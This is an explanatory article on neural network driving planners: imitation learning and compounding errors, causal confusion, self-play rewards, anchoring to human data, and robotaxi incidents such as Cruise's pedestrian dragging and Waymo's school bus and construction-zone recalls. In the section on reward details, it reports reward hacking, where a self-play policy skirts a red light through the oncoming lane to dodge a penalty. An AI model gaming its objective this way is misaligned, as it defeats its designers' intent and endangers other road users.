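# Predicting and verifying neural network driving policies in situations human drivers never meet

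## What is a learned driving policy, and which situations do human drivers never meet?

A driving policy is the function that turns what a car senses into what it does next. In a driverless car, software computes that function many times a second. Engineers used to write most of it by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network instead. A neural network is a mathematical function with hundreds of thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using recorded or simulated driving. A network that chooses the car's path is called a learned planner. Learned planners sometimes respond as no human driver would, and sometimes meet situations for which no human response has been recorded. Whether anyone can predict what the car will do is then a separate question from whether what it does is safe.

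### From sensors to motion

The car takes in measurements from cameras, radar and, in many cars, lidar, which finds the distance to objects by bouncing laser light off them. In the older, modular design, a chain of separate programs processes these measurements. One program detects vehicles, people and signals, the next predicts where they will go, another plans a path among them, and the last converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each program has a clear function, and an engineer can inspect its output. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), also describes drawbacks: a detector may improve on scores that matter little to planning, and each handover between programs can lose information that the sensors captured. Somebody must also decide in advance what to record about every object. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief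 executive of Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can simply list the variables that suffice for good driving.

What a planner usually produces is a trajectory, the planned path of the car over the next few seconds, with its speeds. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write it as a list of future positions and headings,

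τ = {(x_t, y_t, θ_t)}, for t = 1, …, H,

where x and y give the position relative to the car, θ the direction it faces, and H the number of steps. Since the steps are evenly spaced in time, the gaps between positions fix the speed. A simple controller turns the list into steering and acceleration commands. The car carries out only the first command, and then the planner draws up a whole new trajectory from fresh measurements. Any small error therefore changes what the planner sees at the next step.

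An end-to-end model is one jointly trained network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory, or straight to steering and braking. Joint training uses errors in the final path to adjust every part of the network, including the parts that interpret camera images. An end-to-end model can still have modules. The system in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a fast component that fuses sensor data, a slower vision-language model for rare and complicated scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users and generates trajectories. A separate layer then checks those trajectories. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as single networks. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models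 hallucinate and a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising, but the design does affect what an engineer can check. An engineer can compare a list of detected objects with the street, while a path alone gives much less to go on.

Some end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, can also produce text about the scene and the reasons for a maneuver before or while they plan it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short chain of reasoning, and then outputs 64 future positions a tenth of a second apart, all within 99 milliseconds. The text is an output like the path, so a plausible sentence about a cyclist does not establish that the cyclist caused the car to slow.

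### Learning to drive, and testing what was learned

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. Recordings are plentiful, but Guan and colleagues point out that each logged path shows only what one driver did after one particular history, and other paths may have been just as good.

In self-play, a policy learns without recordings of human driving. It learns by trial and error in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, guided by a numerical reward. In Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the reward was +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on driving on the correct side of the road, and the researchers note that a policy could earn it in full while driving in reverse or sideways. They therefore combined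 about 60 years of simulated driving with 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the policy for straying from the human data. In tests against replayed human traffic, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

The two main kinds of test are open-loop, which compares the planner's output with a recording, and closed-loop, in which the car's actions change what happens next. NVIDIA illustrates the difference with a lane change. In an open-loop replay, the car in the next lane follows its recorded path whatever the planner does, whereas in a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic, it can brake. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes. The test against replayed traffic that Cornelisse and colleagues used falls between the two. The policy controlled its own car, but the other cars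 could not react and sometimes hit it from behind, so the at-fault collision figure is more informative than the total.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a network's training and those it meets later, and an input unlike the training examples is out-of-distribution. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. For example, a University of Tartu group trains policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, because it intends to run them only there (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). Engineers can list the conditions in such a domain, but the limits of a network's training are much harder to define. A car can be within its operational design domain, on a mapped street in good weather and at a legal speed, and still meet something unlike anything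 in its training.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

Competent drivers avoid some states, such as being half out of the lane at speed, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of how to recover from them. A planner can still drift into these states through its own small errors. Rowe and colleagues regard this as a structural weakness of copying human logs that more logs alone will not remove. These states are unfamiliar to the network, although a good human driver would usually know what to do in them.

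Other events are so rare that a driver may never meet them in a lifetime, and few recorded responses to them exist. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a planner that considers only free space would drive past, but the better response is to turn round or take another route. Waymo (2026) also simulates encounters with a vehicle driving the wrong way. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has an advantage in such cases, because people can reason about things they have never seen.

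Other inputs look ordinary to a person but not to the network. People are worst at foreseeing these cases because they see no reason to expect trouble. The input may be a slightly altered image, or one from a faulty sensor that a person could still read easily. Ordinary road geometry can also cause problems. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the Tartu policy sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn when it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were out-of-distribution for a network trained only on Tartu's streets. Olson's example is a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. A driver would see a person with a shiny object, but the ball could disrupt cameras and lidar, which both depend on reflected light.

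The last kind of situation arises only because no human is driving. Suppose the traffic signals fail across a district, and hundreds of cars running the same network stop and ask for remote help at once. Human drivers respond to a dark signal in different ways, and they don't rely on a shared remote help service. In a smaller case from the Tartu tests, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it. Both braked, and neither then did anything to clear the road. Two human drivers would probably have settled it with a wave. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that driving without a human in the car reveals novel situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Asking what a human driver would have done is of little use in these cases, because the situation would not have arisen with a human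 driver.

### The arithmetic of rarity

The average licensed driver in the United States covered 13,735 miles in 2024, according to FHWA's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration. Over 58 years of driving that comes to about 800,000 miles. Suppose an event occurs on average once in M miles, and that every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance that a driver who covers n miles meets it at least once is

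P = 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/M).

For an event that occurs once in 10 million miles, n/M is 0.08 and P is 7.7%, so about 12 in 13 drivers will never see it. A fleet that drives 200 million miles should meet it about 20 times. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they cover 200 million in about a year and should meet such an event every two or three weeks.

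| The event occurs once in | Chance in one driver's 800,000 miles | Expected number in 200 million fleet miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 55% | 200 |
| 10 million miles | 7.7% | 20 |
| 100 million miles | 0.8% | 2 |
| 1 billion miles | 0.08% | 0.2 |

The lifetime figure is approximate. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found a lower average of 31.1 miles a day, which makes about 660,000 miles over the same 58 years and lowers the chance from 7.7% to 6.4%. The event in the example is about half as common as a crash with a serious or fatal injury. On the benchmark that Waymo uses, human drivers in the areas where it operates have such a crash about 0.21 times per million miles, or once in 4.8 million miles, which is roughly a 15% chance in a lifetime.

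Human drivers as a group meet rare events often. The AAA survey puts all American driving in 2024 at 2.95 trillion miles, so an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen about 295,000 times that year, or about 800 times a day. But hardly any driver meets it twice, and few of their responses end up in a training set. In a fleet, one policy meets the event repeatedly, and if it responds badly, every car running the same software is liable to do the same. Assuming equal risk per mile also makes the fleet's experience look more varied than it is, since floods and wrong-way drivers cluster by place and hour, and a fleet's 20 encounters could all fall in a single storm. Even the fleet has probably never met an event that occurs once in a billion miles.

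### Human-like, safe and predictable

Some manoeuvres that resemble human driving are safe and others are dangerous, and the same is true of manoeuvres that look odd. Without a human response for comparison, people may assume that an odd manoeuvre is dangerous.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | The car waits at a narrow gap for others to pass. | The car follows the one ahead too closely to stop in time. |
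| **Not human-like** | On the main road, the car gives way to one from a side road, and they do not collide. | The car avoids a red light by going round it through the oncoming lane. |

Both examples in the bottom row come from the Tartu policy. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which two cars would collide at a junction or roundabout if neither changed speed. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, contrary to the usual rule, and no scene ended in a collision. The red-light manoeuvre arose because the simulator penalised crossing a line that spanned only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by using the oncoming lane. Tailgating, the example in the top right cell, is common among human drivers, and a policy that copied them perfectly would tailgate too.

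"Safe" in the bottom left cell means safe when both cars run the same policy, as they did in those scenes. The same manoeuvre can be risky among people, because a human driver might hit a car ahead that brakes on the main road for no visible reason. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data was in a collision in 1.0% of scenes when it drove with copies of itself and in 2.7% when it drove among replayed human traffic, though replayed cars, which could not react, caused some of the extra collisions.

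A third property is predictability, which means that someone can say beforehand what the car will do. Human-like driving helps with this, since people forecast other drivers partly by imagining what they would do themselves. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on tying self-play to a model of human driving, warns that policies which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. But a predictable response need not be human-like or safe. Anyone who knows about the gap in the penalty can foresee the red-light manoeuvre, which is neither. Anyone who expected the Tartu policy to respect the stop lines would have been wrong in most of the 63 scenes, and hiding the lines from the network changed who gave way in only one. Safe human driving can also be hard to predict. At a left turn across traffic, a careful human may wait, creep forward or go, and an observer may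 be unable to say which, even when all three are safe.

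## Why does a learned planner respond differently from a human driver?

A network trained only on human driving can still drive in ways no human would. Training brings its output close to what people did in the recorded scenes, but it may stop driving like a person when the car is half a metre to one side of its recorded position, or it may match people by relying on a cue that no driver would use. A network trained by self-play is not trained to match human driving, and it learns only the habits that its reward favours.

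### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a planner to predict what the driver did in each recorded scene, treating the scenes as independent. On the road, each action changes the next scene, so one small error can take the car into a situation with few recorded examples, where a further error is more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible damage grows with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the network's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the scenes that the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the network's policy and π* the expert's, then

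J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

A planner that decides ten times a second makes T = 100 decisions in ten seconds. If ε = 0.001, it makes at most 10 extra bad decisions. Multiplying T by ε would give only 0.1.

T enters twice because the network has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. Suppose that the network errs only at the first decision, with probability 0.1, and never recovers. Its error rate averaged over 100 decisions is still 0.001, but one drive in ten goes wrong from start to finish, so an average of 10 decisions per drive are spoiled. If the same errors were spread evenly over the drive, again without recovery, the average would be about 4.9, and if the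 car always recovered at once it would be 0.1. Real driving is usually nearer the last case, since a car slightly off centre can steer back, but you can't tell from the error rate on recorded scenes which case applies. With ε = 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing for drives longer than 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, because it then exceeds the number of decisions in the drive.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation. The trained policy then drives, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each state that the policy reached. Those answers join the original data, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The training set therefore comes to include the states that the policy's own mistakes produce. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

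J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant,

where ε′ is the error that remains on the states the policies themselves visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver could put the mistake right within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with T, so the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

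The experiments used video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a kart trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were similar and seldom showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right next to it.

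DAgger is harder to use with a real car because the half-trained policy has to reach dangerous states before an expert can label them. Simulation removes that danger. Rowe and colleagues train camera-based planners in simulated self-play with a DAgger-based method because it needs less experience than learning by trial and error.

Waymo's *Learning to Drive* describes ChauffeurNet, a 2018 planner that learned from about 60 days of expert driving. With plain imitation, it got stuck behind a parked car and could not return to its lane when Waymo's engineers displaced it on a bend. Expert drivers don't make the mistakes a network needs to learn to recover from, so the engineers added mistakes by altering the recordings. They kept the start and end of a path, shifted the car in the middle by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the new position.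 Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the engineers added penalties to train the network to avoid both.

In 20 simulated recoveries on a curved road, the plain imitator never recovered, while the final version recovered every time. Yet in an open-loop test, the plain imitator's plans were closer to the human recordings, so choosing between the two by resemblance to human driving would have meant picking the worse model. The final version was still sometimes too aggressive in rare situations, for example by trying to pass a slow vehicle.

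### Shortcuts that work only in the recordings

Examples of recovery do not help if the network relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera view that includes both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is nearly always on during braking, so a network can achieve a low error by braking whenever it sees the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network does not brake. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked, has less information but drives better because it has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

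Causal confusion is mistaking something that accompanies an action for its cause, such as a lamp that is lit whenever the driver brakes. The network learns p(A | X), which describes the expert's action A when the lamp was in state X. It needs p(A | do(X)), which describes what the expert would do if somebody switched the lamp on or off by hand. Switching the lamp by hand would not affect a human driver's actions. Recordings alone do not separate the two quantities, however many there are, because the lamp and the braking go together in all of them.

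A car's recent path is a more realistic version of the lamp, since it reveals what the driver was already doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment from another group that trained two networks to drive in the video game GTA V. The networks differed only in whether they received the car's past path as an input, and the training already included disturbances inspired by DAgger. The network with the history better predicted human driving held back for testing, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. The results varied a lot between runs (±5.72 and ±2.55 for collisions), so the size of the gap is uncertain. The same reversal appeared in de Haan and colleagues' own tests on Pong, where they added a symbol showing the previous action to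 the screen. With the symbol, the imitator predicted held-out play better but scored fewer points.

The car's own speed can also be such a cue. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, which a camera records as 300 frames. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay still" matches the driver in 299 of them and is wrong only when the light turns green. The rule is more than 99% accurate, but a car that follows it never pulls away. Researchers call this the inertia problem, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) aims to correct. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake-lamp case as the latching problem. A car that stays still at a green light looks baffling or overcautious to people outside, although caution is not the cause.

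ChauffeurNet had a similar weakness. A network that saw its own past motion could learn to ignore a stop sign unless the car was already slowing down. The engineers therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other evidence. To test what the network responded to, they also deleted only the stop sign from its input. The car no longer stopped, so the sign had been causing the stop. De Haan and colleagues propose a more systematic search. If a scene has n separate features, any of them may cause the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to act on any of these sets, then find the right set by letting the network drive or by asking an expert about the states where the sets lead to the most different actions. Twenty features give more than a million sets, and a camera image must first be divided into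 features.

A network can learn a shortcut, such as braking when the car in front brakes rather than when something blocks the road. The shortcut stays hidden in ordinary traffic because the two events rarely occur separately, but unusual situations often separate them. When there is no car in front, this network will fail to brake for an obstacle.

### What a reward for arriving leaves open

Self-play largely avoids both problems, because the policy is exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes during training and has no human actions to match. But many different ways of driving can earn the same reward. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass if both keep right or both keep left, and they collide only if they choose differently. A reward for arriving without a collision is equally high under either convention, so a policy that trains against copies of itself can settle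 on either. This matters little in chess, where a strong player doesn't need to share any conventions with the opponent. On the road, a policy that drives faultlessly among its copies can be dangerous around people who follow a different convention.

The reward can also favour haste, because training methods usually discount later rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues measured an average episode length of 38 steps for a policy trained without human data and 64 for one that they tied to human driving. If the discount is 1% per step, arriving after 38 steps is worth about 30% more than arriving after 64. Most people want to arrive on time and have no reason to save every second.

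The largest demonstration of self-play used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports training a policy in it over 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world, and the same network controlled them all. Each agent received its own random weighting of the reward, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Agents could not see each other's weightings, so each had to cope with all sorts of drivers.

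The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks, two of them based on recorded traffic scenes. On the largest, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of those collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed the rest to scenes that began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian, or to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the car. In long simulations among copies of itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The researchers mention for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures measure different things, because every driver in the simulation was the same network, set to prioritise safety, with less random disturbance than in training. The work also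 left out most of the perception problem, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads must wait until such policies are transferred to real cars.

Human-like driving emerged only partly by itself. The reward included terms for keeping to the lane, facing along it and accelerating gently, and penalties for running red lights and stop signs. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms that somebody had to tune. The reward therefore already included many of the conventions that a reward for safe arrival alone would leave open.

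### When the reward is not quite the rule

The Tartu group's August 2026 study shows how much depends on the details of such terms. Sisask and colleagues tried to follow the GIGAFLOW recipe with a network about a tenth of the size and a map of their own city. Their policies did much worse than GIGAFLOW's in the CARLA simulator, and they watched recordings of the violations to find out why.

| Violations reviewed | Share | What the car did |
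|---|---|---|
| 110 at red lights | about 84% | It had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. |
| | about 16% | It went round the red stop line through the oncoming lane. |
| 117 at stop signs | 62% | It did not stop, and there was no vehicle that it needed to deal with. |
| | 24% | It stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. |
| | 14% | It did not stop, and created a dangerous situation. |

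The larger group of red-light violations occurred because training and CARLA define a violation differently. In training, a car was penalised for touching a red stop line, while CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully in the junction when the light changes. At stop signs, the policy had no incentive to stop. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers chose not to penalise crossing either without stopping. The policy usually treated stop signs like yield signs, giving way only if necessary. The violations in the last row are more serious because the policy also failed to give way.

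In about 18 of the 110 cases, the policy detoured round the end of the red line. This is reward hacking, which means collecting a reward or avoiding a penalty in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. A human who drove this way would know it was cheating, but for the policy the oncoming lane was just a route with a lower penalty. An earlier version took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre could hold, until the researchers added a friction limit to the simulator.

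A loophole in the reward does not mean that every policy will use it. As far as the Tartu researchers can tell, GIGAFLOW modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few red lights, and they do not know why. They propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. Yielding is harder to fix, because a reward for it would depend on whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they have not found a general way to compute that.

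The policy also seldom stopped for pedestrians. In 64 scenes where one walked over a crossing on a fixed path, it stopped in front of the crossing in 14%, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. Passing close behind somebody may avoid contact, but real pedestrians hesitate and turn back, which the simulated ones could not do.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

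Instead of writing every convention into the reward, designers can let a small sample of human driving supply them. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a network by imitation on a few minutes or hours of recordings. They freeze this network, the anchor, and then train a new policy by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from it:

L = L_RL + λ · E[ D_KL(τ ‖ π) ], with D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a | o) ln( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) ).

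Here L is the loss that training minimises, and L_RL is its ordinary self-play part. For an observation o, the anchor assigns each action a the probability τ(a | o), and the new policy assigns it π(a | o). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. E is the average over the situations the new policy encounters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

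Suppose that at a narrow gap the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a penalty of zero. The penalty is 0.37 for a policy that waits half the time and 3.8 for one that waits only once in a hundred times. It is mild for a policy that adds other options and severe for one that almost never does what people usually do. The penalty also applies in the states that the policy reaches, which plain imitation neglects, although the anchor may be a poor guide in states far from its own data.

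The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes, with the other road users replayed from the recordings. The last row is for SMART, an imitation-learning model trained on the whole dataset.

| Human driving used | At-fault collision | Left the road | Arrived with no collision and without leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
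| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days (imitation) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often, so its share of clean arrivals hardly changed. The remaining at-fault collisions were milder. The share with a change of speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies still had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

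Replayed drivers imitate people imperfectly because they cannot brake for the tested car. The total collision rate fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, and the anchored policy probably had more crashes that were not its fault, because it drove more slowly and replayed cars ran into it. Replays can also make a policy look better than it is. Replayed drivers repeat their responses to the car in the original recording, so they may leave a gap or give way for a vehicle that is now somewhere else. An odd manoeuvre never startles them into braking so hard that a third car hits them. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the replays had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but collided in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, so a policy can score well on replays and still be less skilled in traffic that reacts. The scenes last nine seconds each,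 and nobody has yet shown how far the scores carry over to real roads.

*SPACeR* uses a much larger anchor, a traffic model that is trained on human driving and takes the whole scene as input. It also swaps the two sets of probabilities in the penalty, so the penalty is largest for actions that the policy takes often and people take rarely. This raised the score on a scale that compares simulated with recorded traffic to 0.741, from 0.710 for plain self-play.

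An anchor can come from a different city than the one where the car will drive. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that imitated drivers in Boston and moved it to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy reached its destination in 42% of scenes without further training, and in over 90% after anchored self-play on Singapore's map. It also resembled Singapore's drivers more closely after self-play, although its training included no demonstrations from them. Self-play could change Boston habits that conflicted with the map or with avoiding oncoming cars, while the penalty preserved others. Plus (2026), a company that makes driving software for trucks, says it trains by self-play "anchored in real miles" and screens the resulting trajectories with a separate safety layer.

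### The case for departing from human habit

Some researchers regard the imitation penalty as a handicap. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that it ties behaviour to the logged demonstrations, when the point of self-play is to explore beyond them. Human drivers look in one direction at a time and take a moment to react, and their habits reflect these limits. A car with all-round sensors can follow everything in view at once. If it reacts one second sooner than a person and brakes equally hard, it stops about 14 metres shorter from 50 km/h. A policy that copies a person who looked the wrong way or reacted late would lose that advantage.

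The experiments give this argument some support. SMART resembled recorded human driving more closely than Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored policies did, scoring 0.755 for realism against 0.725, but had more than twice their rate of at-fault collisions. The realism measure can also penalise good driving. *SPACeR* describes a scene in which the policy received a low score for legally driving straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. GIGAFLOW's policy also learned to move briefly into the oncoming lane when a car behind was accelerating towards it. Few human drivers would notice the danger in time, and fewer would already have checked that the other lane was clear.

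But that last skill is risky. In one of the five avoidable at-fault collisions that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found, the policy was trying to escape a fast car approaching from behind. The manoeuvre depends on correctly predicting what several other drivers will do, and those drivers have no reason to expect it. Faster reactions can also create risks for other drivers. A car that follows closely because it can brake quickly will sometimes have to brake hard, and the person behind it still reacts at human speed.

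A learned planner has the most reason to depart from human habit where safety depends mainly on the car's own sensing and control, such as when noticing a cyclist beside the rear wheel or braking early for a blocked lane. It has the least reason where safety depends on a shared expectation, such as who goes first at a junction. A KL penalty grows with how unusual an action is among human drivers, so a swerve that saves a life and a turn into the wrong lane can receive the same penalty. Only the reward for avoiding collisions separates them, and only in the kinds of traffic that the simulator contains.

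## What have driverless cars done in unusual situations on public roads?

Most failures of driverless cars on public roads have happened in situations that human drivers meet and usually handle, such as a stopped school bus, a coned-off lane or an officer directing traffic. A few of the situations were rare, and one could not have arisen with people at the wheel. Nothing in the public record identifies the learned planner as the specific cause of any of these failures. Much of that record consists of recall filings written by the companies themselves, which describe perception, prediction and planning together in a few sentences.

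### A pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph.

Hardly any driver will ever see another vehicle throw somebody in front of their car, but Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's software registered a collision but classified it as a side impact, and it failed to track the woman once she was under the car. After a side impact, the car would normally pull over to clear the road. On this evidence, the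 fault lay in perception and in a rule for what to do after a crash, rather than in a learned planner's choice of path.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay put after a collision of this kind. By then it had stopped driverless service. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

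### Dark signals across a city

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers occasionally meet dark signals and treat them as all-way stops. Waymo had designed its cars to do the same, and by its own count they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and cars waited in the road.

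This situation arises only because no human is driving. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have found nothing wrong, since the staff would have answered promptly. Waymo blamed the confirmation procedure and the limited capacity of its remote staff, not the planner. It said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation, and that it was revising the confirmation procedure, which dated from when its fleet was smaller.

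### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In a letter to Waymo, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described a car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car passed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, then turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side.

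The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. In one, according to the district's letter as reported by The Robot Report, the car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked whether the company had done so.

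Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, when a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

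In these cases the car responded to the bus before driving on, so it had not simply failed to detect it. The fault came from new predictions acting on an older priority. Waymo did not state how much of the predictions or the priority is learned, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the planner was responsible. Knowledge of a car's behaviour can also go out of date quickly. Anyone who had watched these cars wait properly for school buses in the spring would have expected the same in the autumn, but an update to a different part of the software had changed their behaviour.

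Remote staff were involved in at least one later case. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in Austin, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

A stopped school bus fits none of the four kinds of unfamiliar situation well. Drivers meet one on many school days, and most know to wait until the lights go off. Some still pass illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often drivers do this before deciding on the recall.

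### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in spring 2026. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

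Human drivers pass roadworks all the time, and most would have stayed on the open side of the cones. These closures therefore seem to be among the scenes that are ordinary for human drivers but not for the network. A car that entered one was also travelling at speed in a closed lane, which competent drivers avoid.

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that failed to recognise the zone had a problem with perception or with its information about closures, while one that recognised the zone and entered anyway to avoid another hazard made a planning mistake. The report does not specify how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each problem, but the separate layer that checks Waymo's trajectories did not keep them out of the zone.

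An earlier recall, over flooded roads, points more clearly to a fault in planning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. This mistake could have come from a trained network or from a rule an engineer wrote.

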